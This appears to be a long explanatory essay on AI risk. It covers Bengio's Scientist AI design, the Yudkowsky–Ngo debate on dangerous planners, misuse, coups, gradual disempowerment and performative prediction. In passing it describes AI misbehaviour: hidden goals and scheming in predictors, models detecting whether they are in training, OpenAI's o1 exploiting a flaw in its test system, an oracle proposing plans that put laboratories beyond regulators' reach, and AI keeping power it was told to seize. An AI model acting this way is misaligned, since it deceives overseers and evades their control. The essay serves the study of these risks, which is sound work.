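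According to the paper, this figure is only illustrative and the theorem does not assume independence. But the figure depends almost entirely on the mistakes being independent. Suppose a network underestimates the harm in any advice that sounds encouraging. That one flaw could produce all 10,000 mistakes. If one network in a hundred had the flaw, R_shell would be at least 1%. The bound would then be useless if training could make the dangerous share a hundred times larger.

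Bengio and colleagues respond to this kind of worry by arguing that a widespread flaw would usually increase the training loss and so move the network into a different band. This does not fix the simple bound, because R_shell is the share in the *worst* band. An appendix gives a more refined bound that treats each band separately, but it needs further assumptions. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this bound could fail if harmful mistakes lay in directions where a network can change a great deal without affecting its loss much.

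R_shell would also be hard to measure. Networks with random settings almost never predict well, so researchers cannot simply sample accurate ones and count how many are dangerous. Bengio and colleagues suggest training many networks and searching for dangerous ones with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare, but the claim could still be false if the search found none.

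### Whether training favours them by accident

Consequence-invariant training removes the most obvious reason for C_bad to be large, because it never rewards a network for causing harm. But training also favours internal structures that are easier to reach through many small adjustments, and this has nothing to do with consequences. To predict people, for instance, a network has to predict their plans, and it may develop some machinery for planning to do so. That machinery is not a goal, but if it made coordinated deception easier to reach, training could accidentally increase the share of dangerous predictors.

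To look for this, the paper suggests taking networks with similar losses and checking whether the features that guide training, such as the size and direction of the next adjustment, also predict which networks are dangerous. If they did, C_bad could be large. The paper reports no results from such a test, so the claim that C_bad is small rests mainly on the lack of a reason why training would favor dangerous predictors.

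### What the argument leaves out

The theorem covers only harm from a predictor's own coordinated errors, not mistakes that result from too little data or computing power. It also measures danger by the posterior's estimates, so it offers no protection from a hazard if the data give no sign of it.

The theorem doesn't cover misuse either. The 2025 paper acknowledges that people could use Scientist AI to design biological weapons or write propaganda. The guardrail might refuse to help, but the theorem doesn't cover someone who removes the guardrail and asks the Predictor directly. The theorem is also designed for harms that require many errors or very large ones, and a single accurate answer about a weapon involves no error.

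Agents built on top of the Predictor are also excluded. A user could repeatedly ask what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carry out each answer and include the results in the next question. The Predictor has no memory between questions, but the user's software could supply it. The whole system would then be an agent, like the automated chief executive that Carlsmith imagined. Bengio and colleagues say that technical measures alone cannot prevent such uses, and that laws and international treaties will also be needed.

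Several other problems are left for later work, including deliberately corrupted data, questions designed to fool the system, and groups of predictors that interact.

### Objections and replies

One objection is that science requires action, because researchers have to run experiments and respond to what they find. Bengio and colleagues reply that Scientist AI could choose the experiments and leave people to carry them out. It would look for the experiments that would best distinguish between competing theories. If two theories about why a battery fails both predict that it will fail faster in the heat, heating it would do little to show which is right. They also point out that AI already predicts protein structures without being an agent.

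This is a good answer to the claim that *discovery* requires a goal-directed AI, but it does less to show that the arrangement would be as fast or cheap as an agent that runs its own laboratory. Companies might prefer the agent. In the 2026 paper, the scaffold can search databases and run programs under rules that people can inspect, which would save some time. The paper leaves the safety of more independent systems to future work.

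A second worry is that goals could develop inside the Predictor even though nobody rewarded them. Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that a theory with a hidden agenda would be longer than one without, and so would start with a much lower probability. They added that scheming would use computation the network needed for accurate predictions. The first argument applies to the theories the system writes down, but a goal could instead be hidden in the network that approximates them. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues treated that possibility as one more way for a predictor to depart from the posterior, so their answer to it depends on C_bad and R_shell being small.

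The last objection is that an accurate answer could itself be dangerous. Somebody might ask how to cure a disease as quickly as possible, and the most accurate answer might be to build a powerful agent. The Predictor would have no wish for anyone to build it, but the advice could be just as dangerous as if it did. The 2025 paper accepts that the risks of instrumental goals could return when people ask for plans, because a plan that is likely to succeed may involve gaining power. Its main reply is that the guardrail would estimate the harm from releasing the plan and withhold it if the risk was too high. That would help only if the designers had included this sort of harm in the estimate and the Predictor could foresee what people would do with the advice.

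### What LawZero has built

Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026) reports that LawZero began work in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic donors, and describes Scientist AI as still being built. In July 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia donated computing resources, which LawZero (2026) said would be essential for training and evaluating core parts of the system at scale.

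The published work is mostly theoretical. Neither the 2025 paper nor the 2026 paper reports tests of a trained Scientist AI. According to the 2025 paper, researchers had tried the proposed methods for approximating a posterior over theories only in specialised subjects, using networks much smaller than the leading AI models.

One experiment on LawZero's research page used existing language models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, either by blanking out part of the activity or by adding random noise. They then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed, and the models often answered with perfect accuracy. Developers have used blanking during training and sometimes add noise when a model is in use, so a model might be able to detect from its internal activity whether it is being trained. This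 is a reason to be cautious about relying on a model's good behaviour in training, but the experiment does not test the Scientist AI design.

In 2025, LawZero's short-term plan was to adapt an existing language model as a guardrail for other AI systems. LawZero expected this to be quicker than building a Scientist AI from scratch but to give weaker assurances, because the model would already have learned to imitate people. The Predictor in the 2026 argument does not start from such a model. According to that argument, rewriting the data would not lose any information that a language model needs, so a Predictor could in principle be as capable as a language model, but this has not yet been tested with current training methods.

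## The view that high capability is dangerous in any form

Bengio and colleagues accept that an accurate plan could be dangerous even if the system that wrote it had no wish for anyone to follow it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute), his colleague Nate Soares and the AI safety researcher John Wentworth go further. They think any system that can find plans for sufficiently hard goals is dangerous by default, whether it carries out the plans or only prints them. If they are right, Karnofsky's distinction between tools and agents makes little difference, because the danger comes mainly from finding the plan, which a tool also does.

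### The argument about plans

Yudkowsky defended this view in a long written debate with the AI researcher Richard Ngo in September 2021. To argue that the danger does not depend on anything like a mind, he described an imaginary time machine that emits whatever signals will in fact lead to more paperclips. Some of those signals might kill the people who would otherwise switch it off. The machine has no beliefs or desires. It is dangerous because killing those people would lead to more paperclips, and the machine is powerful enough to find signals that do this.

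The argument can be set out in three premises and a conclusion:

1. Hard goals in the real world need plans that overcome many obstacles, including some that nobody foresaw.
2. Most plans that can do this also gather resources and resist interference, in ways that would harm people.
3. People cannot reliably tell the harmful plans from the harmless ones.
4. An oracle that only prints such plans is therefore dangerous once someone follows them.

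A plan to cure cancer will fail at the first surprise unless it includes ways to notice trouble and get back on course. Its parts also have to support each other. Soares gives the example of a plan that trades five oranges for two apples and then the apples for four oranges, which wastes effort and loses an orange. A plan full of such conflicts achieves little, so one that achieves a great deal will look as though a single goal governed every step.

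Soares compares such a plan to a laser that refocuses itself in fog and corrects for mirrors in its path. People who try to stop or redirect the project are also obstacles, so a plan that is good at overcoming obstacles will tend to overcome them too, unless something rules that out. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a paraphrase of a conversation with Wentworth, describes a list of every possible plan to cure cancer, ranked by chance of success. It claims that most of the plans that might work involve acquiring resources, usually in ways that conflict with human values, because it takes far more information to describe human values than to describe the pursuit of a goal.

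Yudkowsky accepted that a safe planner might be possible. He compared the problem to building a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones. Somebody who understood the system well enough could do it, but ordinary training on red cars would produce a system that could drive both. He expected training in advanced engineering to produce skills that would also work against people, and he doubted that developers would learn in time to build a system with only the engineering ability.

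### How a plan to cure cancer could go wrong

Suppose a health ministry asks an oracle for the plan most likely to cure a certain cancer within ten years. The oracle compares two versions of a plan for a network of automated laboratories. In the first, which it gives a 60% chance of success, the laboratories stop work whenever a regulator objects. In the second, which it gives a 70% chance, the software that runs the laboratories copies itself to computers in several countries so that no single regulator can halt it. The oracle has no wish to free the laboratories from human control. It prints the harmful second version because the ministry asked for the highest chance of success and said nothing about being able to stop the laboratories.

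A reviewer could easily miss a danger in the oracle's plan. For example, keeping copies of important software in several countries looks like a sensible precaution against fires and power cuts. The plan might also run to thousands of pages, with computer code and molecular designs that no one person understands. Two steps that are harmless separately might be dangerous together. Training could make this worse, because rewarding the oracle for plans that reviewers approve also rewards it for including dangers they overlook.

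The ministry could ask for many plans and reject the bad ones. How well this works depends on how common harmful plans are. Suppose reviewers catch 95% of harmful plans and never reject a harmless one. If 990 of 1,000 working plans are harmful, about 50 harmful plans and 10 harmless ones will pass, so most approved plans will be harmful. If only 500 are harmful, 25 harmful plans and 500 harmless ones will pass, so fewer than 5% of approved plans will be harmful.

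Nobody knows the real proportion, and counting every possible plan would not reveal it, because an oracle does not pick plans at random. A system that learned from human writing may mostly suggest the kinds of plans that people suggest, which usually leave regulators in place. Yudkowsky answered in the debate that if such a plan were enough, people could already have thought of it and carried it out. His answer is more persuasive for the task he had in mind, stopping everyone else in the world from building dangerous AI, than for medical research, where a good plan may require more reading and calculation than people have time for.

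### Ngo's replies

Ngo agreed that an AI of unlimited ability would be very hard to control. But he expected people to have systems much better than humans at research before they had systems much better than humans at seizing power.

Like LeCun, Ngo argued that people want power largely because of how they evolved. He added that evolution did very little to make them good at science. A system trained mainly to answer questions would have less need for persistence, long-term memory or self-awareness. Ngo imagined one that analyses experiments brilliantly for a few days but loses track of what it is doing if it runs for a month.

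Yudkowsky replied that science is hard to separate from planning, since a scientist has to form hypotheses about the real world and choose experiments by predicting their results. He also doubted that limits from training would last, recalling a language model that was trained on passages of about 380 tokens, or word fragments, and then coped with about 4,000. Companies also have reasons to remove the limit Ngo described, because customers want systems that can finish long projects.

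Ngo also suggested that a system could aim at something other than an outcome, such as obedience, or plans with particular properties. In the cancer example, an oracle might prefer the first version because it leaves regulators in charge, even though it is less likely to succeed. Yudkowsky thought such aims were harder to instil. An official with a goal can adapt to new circumstances, while one who only follows rules needs an enormous rulebook to cover them all. MIRI had also tried and failed to describe mathematically an agent that would let people shut it down but would not try to make them do so. Ngo accepted that rules could not simply replace goals, but still saw no reason why a broad aim like obedience should be less natural than an aim about outcomes. MIRI's failure shows that the ideal is hard to define, but a system could be deferential enough to be useful without meeting it.

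He then distinguished between working out how to reach a goal and choosing what to say in order to reach one. A planner that answers questions about imaginary situations does only the first. Yudkowsky agreed that this would be somewhat safer if anyone could build it. But a user could describe the real world as the imaginary situation, and a short program could then carry out the answer.

Both men agreed that some powerful searches are harmless. A chess program examines a huge number of positions and beats every human player, but it does nothing to stop people from switching it off. They disagreed about where the danger begins between playing chess and taking over the galaxy. In a comment on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, Ngo replaced "cure cancer" in the argument with other tasks, including beating a chess grandmaster, solving the Riemann hypothesis, founding a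 billion-dollar company and taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same structure for each task, but it is clearly wrong about chess. Ngo guessed that it was also wrong about the Riemann hypothesis, though he was willing to grant it for taking over the galaxy.

Another commenter proposed that a task is safer if it is easier and more isolated from the real world. Ngo thought this made sense, but asked why the danger should begin at one level of difficulty and not at half or ten times that level. A third participant admitted that nobody knows the exact threshold. This is a serious gap, because most of the practical disagreement is about tasks roughly as hard as curing cancer, and one cannot tell from the premises whether curing cancer is above or below the threshold.

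### What the search is aiming at

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, joined the discussion in November 2021. He agreed that ambitious plans require reasoning about how to reach a goal, but thought this was frightening only if the goal was bad. He asked whether Soares, with enhanced intelligence, could write a plan that helped an alien civilisation and left the aliens able to correct it. Soares said he could, but would not be motivated to. Shah concluded that the danger depends on what the planner is aiming at. Soares agreed that a powerful system that only produced plans people could correct would solve most of the problem, but said the hard part was getting the system to aim at this.

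Soares thinks that people do not know how to control what the search selects, and that having the system print its plans instead of acting on them helps very little. He does not think that every powerful plan is harmful, or that capability would still be dangerous if people had that control.

Shah thought that having people carry out an oracle's plans might help more than that. To cause a catastrophe, a plan would have to be complicated enough that those people did not realise where it was leading. A system would therefore have to be more intelligent to be dangerous, perhaps by enough for people to use AI to make its successors safer. He suggested systems that would describe the parts of a neural network in words, rewrite a network as readable code, or search for questions that make another system misbehave. Yudkowsky expected such tools to give people better evidence that an AI was dangerous,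 but not a way to fix it.

Shah expected AI systems to gradually replace shallow rules of thumb with deeper ones, while Soares expected a sharper change once systems could make plans that held together over many steps. If Shah is right, people will see weaker versions of the problem first and can learn from them. Yudkowsky accepted that early failures would teach people something, but thought the lesson might only be that the problem was harder than they had hoped.

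### Solving long tasks and wanting things

In a 2023 essay, *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense*, Soares extended the argument from plans to the systems that make them. In the behaviourist sense, a system wants a result if it keeps steering towards that result whatever gets in the way. The definition concerns only behaviour, so a system could meet it without having feelings. Soares argued that a system cannot become good at long tasks in an unpredictable world without coming to behave this way.

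Part of the reason is efficiency. A project with 20 stages, each of which could go wrong in ten ways, has 10^20 possible combinations of problems, and no training process could prepare a separate response to each one. It is much more efficient for a system to keep track of the result it is supposed to reach and work out what to do when something goes wrong.

Yudkowsky and Soares restated the claim in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that training an AI to succeed at hard tasks also trains it to act as though it wants to succeed. One of their examples is a hacking test in which OpenAI's o1 model had to get a secret from a server that had failed to start. The model found a weakness in the test system itself, used it to start the server and got the secret.

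This is good evidence that ability and persistence go together, and that persistence can lead a system to act in ways its testers did not have in mind. It does not show that o1 wanted anything once the test was over. A chess program also steers towards checkmate from almost any position, but it pursues nothing outside the game. Yudkowsky and Soares expect more capable systems to pursue aims beyond their tasks, because rewarding success does not fully determine what a system will pursue. The link between long tasks and wanting does not establish this separate claim.

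### The mathematical results of 2026

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely connected to the distribution of the prime numbers, has long featured in discussions of AI risk. Alignment Forum's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* describes an imaginary AI that is asked to prove the hypothesis and turns the solar system into computing hardware, killing all humans in the process. The idea may have come from Marvin Minsky.

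In 2026 AI systems made rapid progress on problems of this kind. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) reports that in May an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim in geometry. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described an unreleased version of Claude that had tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis. It failed, but in the process it raised the proven minimum share of zeros that obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. Developers have also had many AI agents work together on hard mathematical problems.

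These results count against the idea that a problem's difficulty is enough to make any system that solves it dangerous. However, Yudkowsky had already made an exception for mathematics in 2021. He thought it would be much easier to build a safe system for proving theorems than one for most other superhuman work, and said he would change his research plans at once if a formal proof could save the world.

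He had imagined that such a system might succeed by combining a huge number of shallow patterns with a lot of search. Some of the 2026 work may fit that description. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* sorts the results up to August into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques, and *The Month AI Conquered Math* quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI as saying that the company's Astra model was not building new branches of mathematics. But the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said in Scientific American's *No, AI Didn't Just Solve the Thorniest Problem in Math* that Claude's result seemed to provide the "new real idea" the problem had needed.

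The systems were also more general than the problems they worked on. Claude is a general-purpose model that has learned a great deal about people and computers, and it could work on the zeta function without treating mathematicians as obstacles. This supports Ngo's expectation that deep understanding would arrive without a matching drive for power. But the breadth of these models also fits Yudkowsky's comparison with red and blue cars. In July Anthropic had published two AI-derived results in cryptanalysis, the study of breaking codes, so developers who improve a model's mathematics may also be improving skills useful for breaking into computers.

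The results provide little evidence about whether most successful plans in the real world gather resources and resist interference. Mathematicians trying to prove a theorem don't face an opponent who adapts to their methods, or a regulator or competitor who can block the work. More computing power helps, which is why the old thought experiment seemed plausible, but developers can supply it. Even a large team of agents that divides up the work and revises its plans can succeed without influencing anyone outside the project.

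Checking is also much less of a problem in mathematics. A computer can verify every step of a proof written in a formal language, however clever or deceptive its author. No program can verify in this way that a plan to cure cancer leaves people in control. Such a plan is more like a proof in ordinary language, and experts already worry about those. The mathematician Terence Tao warned in Live Science's *Proof by intimidation* that AI arguments look convincing whether they are right or wrong, and that AIs "will cheat like crazy" to reach a goal. A medical plan is even harder to check than such a proof, because its flaws may not be on the page. They may depend on how a regulator, a rival company or a patient will react, so a reader could understand every line and still miss them.

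## The view that people supply the agency the system lacks

A reviewer might miss the danger in a plan, or might see it and carry out the plan for that reason. Yudkowsky, Soares and their critics mostly discussed people who want something good from a powerful system. If someone wants to use the system for harm, it can be dangerous without any goal of its own, and making it more accurate and obedient increases the danger.

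### A planner outside the machine

Carlsmith's argument concerns machines that combine advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. But a catastrophe may require only that people and machines have all three between them. People already plan years ahead and understand how power is useful, and Carlsmith observes that almost everyone seeks some kind of power in some circumstances. A would-be tyrant usually lacks the ability to get enough difficult work done. AI could supply that ability without making any plans of its own, so the danger might arrive before the systems Carlsmith worries about.

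A variant of the paperclip story illustrates this. Suppose the machine is superb at any work it is given, but only its owner has a strategy and understands the machine's situation. The owner writes step-by-step plans, takes over whenever the work calls for strategic judgement, hides the operation from anyone who might interfere, and runs more copies of the machine as the owner's power grows, until everyone else is dead or permanently powerless.

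This story shows that a person and a machine can divide the three properties between them. It does not show that the owner would succeed, because the story assumes his success. One person can also direct only a limited amount of work. An owner who makes a strategic decision every ten minutes for twelve hours a day makes 72 a day. If 10,000 copies of the system each need one such decision daily, the job takes about 140 people, any of whom could go to the police. The owner could let the system make more of the decisions, but then the system would be doing the planning it was supposed to lack.

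Stuxnet is a real example of this division of labour. The United States developed this malicious program to sabotage centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. Its makers supplied all of the strategy, through years of planning and detailed intelligence work. A government needed those years to attack one kind of machine in one country, which is far short of a catastrophe. AI could shorten that work without becoming an agent, for instance by sorting the intelligence, writing the code and suggesting plans for people to choose from.

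### Whether this is a separate danger

One objection is that this is the familiar problem of *dual-use* technology, which people can use for good or harm. Defenders of the argument point to three differences. A single AI system could help with science, hacking, persuasion and strategy, while a nuclear weapon can only destroy. Copying software costs almost nothing, while building a nuclear bomb requires rare materials. AI systems also keep improving, so rules written for one system may not suit the next.

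The point about copying is the strongest, but it applies fully only once outsiders can get the model itself, because a company that runs a model on its own computers can watch for misuse and cut off customers. These differences don't make the misuse of AI a new kind of problem, but it can still be serious. Nuclear weapons have no agency, yet people have good reason to fear that they could destroy a civilization.

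Another objection is that the argument only moves the agency from the system to people. An owner together with a tool might count as a single agent, like Carlsmith's automated chief executive. Defenders reply that the location of the agency matters because governments already have laws, police and access controls that work on people, whereas controlling a misaligned machine requires new technical methods. Conspirators also have limited attention, and they have to talk to each other and buy things, which gives investigators evidence to find.

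These three differences are a good reason to treat the two problems separately. They don't support the view that the problems are equally bad, because all three make the human-led threat easier to stop. The differences shrink as AI takes over more of the conspirators' work.

Whether solving alignment for autonomous agents would also prevent misuse, as some people hope, depends on what alignment means. A system that does what its user wants would be very useful to a dictator. Developers could train it to refuse, but somebody would have to decide which people and orders it should refuse.

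The last objection is that humanity could recover from misuse, however terrible. Defenders answer that a successful owner would take away everyone else's ability to shape the future, and might then kill them to remove potential rivals. They are right that permanent rule by one person would be an existential catastrophe even if everybody survived. But they assume the rule would be permanent, which is what the objection disputes.

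*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes human extinction, a collapse from which civilization can never recover, and a permanent loss of human influence. According to the paper, showing that AI could lead to any of these through a disaster requires separate evidence for each step: AI contributes to some harm, the harm spreads, attempts to stop it fail, and attempts to preserve or rebuild what people need also fail. People live in many places and circumstances, so even an unprecedented global disaster would not automatically kill them all. By this standard, the defenders' reply is incomplete until it explains why too few people would survive an attack to rebuild, or why a dictator's regime would never fall.

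### Mass harm on purpose

In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) sort risks by what is mainly responsible for them. People are mainly responsible for misuse, the AI system for misalignment, and the interaction of many systems and institutions for systemic risk. In their account of misuse, the AI may work exactly as its designers intended. They think one motivated person with AI help could do what once took a team of experts and a lot of money.

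Deliberate mass harm requires the least agency from the AI. If an attacker lacks only knowledge, a system that answers questions is enough, because the attacker can do the rest. An agent would be more useful in some attacks, such as breaking into thousands of computer networks at once. How much AI adds to what attackers could do without it has to be measured.

It is much easier to see how such an attack could cause a catastrophe than how it could cause an existential one. Grey and Segerie cite the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe's population, and the 1918 flu, which killed 50 to 100 million people, as catastrophes that allow for recovery. An engineered disease could be worse than either, but it would have to overcome quarantine, medicine and distance almost everywhere to end humanity. Also, most people who want to use violence for political ends want to survive it.

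### Seizing power with fewer accomplices

A small group that wants to rule a country has always needed many other people. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces, and that those people can refuse orders or overthrow the government. AI that could do the work of soldiers, analysts and officials would weaken this check on power. A head of state could replace reluctant staff with systems that obey only the head of state. Someone at an AI company could secretly train a model to serve them, and the government might later adopt it. A few people might also have sole use of systems far better at strategy and hacking than anyone else's.

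Suppose a coup needs 1,000 participants, and each has an independent 1% chance of giving it away. The chance that it stays secret is 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. If AI reduces the number of people needed to 20, the chance rises to about 82%. Real conspirators influence each other, and many soldiers learn of a coup only on the day, so the first figure understates the plotters' chances. The comparison still shows how much they could gain by needing fewer people.

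This route requires a lot of agency from the AI. Systems that patrol a city or run a ministry have to plan and adjust without waiting for instructions, and they need wide reach. They do not need their own drive to seek power, because the plotters supply it. At first, AI could help in ways that require less agency, such as monitoring opponents or writing propaganda.

Plotters who replace people with AI also lose the people who could check what the AI is doing. If the AI had different aims from the plotters, it could keep the power it had been told to seize, turning an attempted coup into a loss of control.

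### Trusting a system that is wrong

People can also cause a catastrophe by believing a mistaken answer. Suppose a program monitors satellite and radar data for missile attacks, which happen on one day in a million. The program almost never misses an attack, but it raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000. Over a million days it would give about 100 false alarms and one true one, so any given alarm would have only about a 1% chance of being real. An officer who knew only that the program was right on 99.99% of days might believe an alarm.

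The program needs no agency to label data, and a wrong label is the kind of error that Karnofsky expected from tools. The danger depends on who sees the alarm, how long they have to decide, and whether they can check it against an independent source. If two rival countries both fear a surprise attack, each has a reason to shorten that time. A country also cannot recall its missiles after launching them, whereas the hospitals that relied on a faulty sepsis tool could stop using it.

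### Losing influence by degrees

Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower route in which no AI system seeks power and nobody intends the result. They think economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but more because these institutions cannot work without people. Pay for labour makes up about 60% of US gross domestic product (GDP), and consumer spending equals about 70% of it, so businesses need people both as workers and as customers. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, which has given them reasons to educate people and extend political rights. Even a harmful ideology needs enough living followers to spread it.

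This dependence would weaken if AI did most work better and more cheaply. A company that insisted on human approval for every decision would lose business to faster rivals. Students would have less reason to spend years learning skills that AI was about to acquire, and employers would then be more likely to choose AI. Some oil-rich states do not depend on taxing their citizens, and such governments tend to be less responsive to them. A state that lived off taxes on AI profits might also become less responsive.

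Some obvious remedies would ease the problem in one area but worsen it in another. If the government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people could afford food again, but they would depend on the state for money, and the state would no longer need their taxes. Similarly, a government that protects people from manipulative AI content gains more control over what they read and hear.

In the milder version of this future, people stay rich but lose influence, and strong economic growth hides the change. In the harsher version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many cannot afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in extinction or something similar. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent gradual disempowerment.

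Each AI system in this story could be doing its own job as requested. But systems that replace most workers and managers would have to plan and act, so the story involves both agency and very wide deployment. It lacks only power-seeking by the AI. The story is therefore a good reason not to assume that an AI is safe because it wasn't trained to seek power, but a much weaker reason to think that a system that only answers questions is dangerous.

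Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down. People notice what is happening to them, argue about what it means, and organise. Jedlička compares this to a bank run, in which the belief that a bank will fail makes it fail. People's expectations about AI could likewise set off a major political conflict before AI had the predicted effects.

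This is a strong objection to the idea that people would drift into powerlessness without resisting, but a weaker one to the claim that their resistance would fail. Strikes and protests work largely because employers and governments need the people who take part, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI would reduce that need and help governments prevent unrest. The outcome may depend on whether people object while they are still needed. Still, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, handing over decisions is not a permanent loss of influence if people keep a realistic way to take them back.

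### Comparison with loss of control

The table compares these routes with a loss of control to AI systems that seek power.

| Route | Does the threat adapt? | Does human attention limit it? | How visible is it? | How early could it come? | Can people recover? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Yes, without human help | Hardly | Systems may hide their aims | Once capable agents have harmful aims | Hardest, because the systems may resist |
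| Deliberate mass harm | Yes, through the attackers | Yes, though less as AI does more | Plans are hidden, but the harm is obvious | Once AI supplies what attackers lack | Probably, unless very few survive |
| Seizure of power | Yes, through the plotters and their AI | Less as AI replaces staff | Preparations may be secret | Once AI can do the work of many supporters | Hard if the regime no longer needs people |
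| Mistaken reliance | No | No, because errors can repeat automatically | Often hidden until someone acts on the error | Already possible | Depends on the damage |
| Gradual disempowerment | Only through competition and lobbying | No | Steps are visible, but their direction is easy to miss | Probably over many years | Easier early than late |

The main reason to fear a loss of control more than the other routes is that an AI system could adapt to people's defences. Carlsmith's comparison with nuclear contamination, which does not fight back, fits mistaken reliance well but not misuse, because attackers and plotters fight back and can use AI to get around each new defence. They are still slower than an AI system that needs no instructions, and a government can arrest them.

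Gradual disempowerment has no adversary, but people also have no obvious moment to act against it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as an unintentional process that involves many agents and has no single defining event. Much of the work of preventing it would therefore fall to the people who manage AI's role in the economy and protect living standards, rather than to the developers of any one model.

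The case for worrying about misuse first depends heavily on timing. Even if autonomous systems would eventually be more dangerous, a threat that arrives years earlier deserves attention sooner. This argument was more persuasive when AI could do impressive work but could not plan much. Companies now sell agents that carry out long tasks, so the period in which AI is highly capable but still needs people to do the planning may not last many years.

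### How specialists rank the risks

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries to compare 24 risks. They used the *Delphi method*, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. The three rounds took place between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy.

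If governments and companies took no further measures against AI risks, the experts gave these average probabilities of catastrophic harm:

| Risk | Probability |
|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | about 17% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% |
| False information | 12.8% |

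The experts therefore thought deliberate attacks and concentrated power were at least as likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030 as misaligned AI. But the differences are small, the 95% interval for weapons and cyberattacks runs from 15.1% to 27.5%, and different experts rated different risks. The categories also match the routes only loosely, because "dangerous capabilities" covers misuse, misalignment and accidents, and "concentration of power" includes ordinary inequality as well as coups.

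The experts were less worried about overreliance, which came 20th by average severity but eighth when the whole panel chose the three risks that concerned them most. Saeri and colleagues suggest the experts may have cared about harms the severity scale did not capture well. They also note that the experts may have found it easier to imagine a security disaster reaching the catastrophic level than a gradual social change. A five-year limit would strengthen this effect, since gradual disempowerment could take longer.

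The absolute numbers deserve more caution than the ranking. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be unusually worried about it, and Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme events than skilled forecasters do. Participants in earlier forecasting tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01% to 0.35%, but for a much more strictly defined catastrophe, such as one that kills 800 million people. The financial threshold in the Delphi study is a tenth of the $1 trillion in Carlsmith's argument, so a disaster could easily pass it without threatening humanity's future.

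When the experts assumed that governments and companies would make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, the average probability fell to 12% for weapons and cyberattacks, 11% for concentration of power and 9% for misaligned AI. One expert thought concentration of power would be especially hard to reduce because the organisations that develop AI are often in the best position to profit from it. Better safeguards on a model would not change that. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the research team's summary, recommends measures such as competition policy and labour protections alongside technical ones. It adds that a country with strict rules on dangerous capabilities could still be at risk from AI developed in a country without them.

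## Whether a system that only predicts can steer events

A system that only predicts could steer events if it can improve its record by making forecasts that come true because people act on them. Such forecasts are harder to prove wrong than a false alarm from a missile-warning program, which an independent check can expose.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is about. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A prediction can also make its outcome less likely, as when a warning of a traffic jam sends drivers elsewhere.

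*Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts that the economist Oskar Morgenstern thought this problem invalidated any influential economic forecast. In the 1950s other economists answered that a forecast can still be right after people react to it, as long as a small change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in the outcome. Such a forecast is *self-consistent*, meaning that it equals the probability of the event once people have seen the forecast.

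A *proper scoring rule* scores forecasts so that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe, as long as the forecast cannot affect the event. A common one is squared error, where lower is better. A forecast of 70% for something that then happens has a squared error of (1 − 0.7)², or 0.09.

Suppose a newspaper's AI can publish either a 20% or a 99% forecast that a bank will fail. If it publishes 20%, few people withdraw their money and the bank has a 20% chance of failing. If it publishes 99%, depositors rush to withdraw and the chance is 99%. Either forecast is therefore honest, because it matches the true probability once published. The expected squared error of such a forecast *p* is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.16 for the 20% forecast and 0.0099 for the 99% forecast. If the newspaper keeps whichever forecaster has the lowest average squared error, which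 doesn't include depositors' losses, it will favour one that publishes the 99% forecast.

The score favours the forecast that makes the outcome more certain, and that outcome need not be a disaster. If the bank had a 1% chance of failing after a calm forecast and an 80% chance after an alarming one, the calm forecast would score better.

Rewarding accuracy can also favour a false forecast. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, proved that under fairly mild assumptions the best-scoring forecast almost never matches the probability that results from publishing it. Suppose publishing a forecast *p* makes a bank's chance of failing 0.3 + 0.5*p*. Only a forecast of 60% matches the resulting chance, and its expected squared error is 0.24. A forecast of 100% raises the chance to 80%, yet its expected squared error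 is only 0.20. For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues found scoring rules that keep the best-scoring forecast as close as desired to the resulting probability, but these rules make accuracy matter enormously more at some probabilities than at others. No scoring rule can guarantee such closeness when there are three or more possible outcomes.

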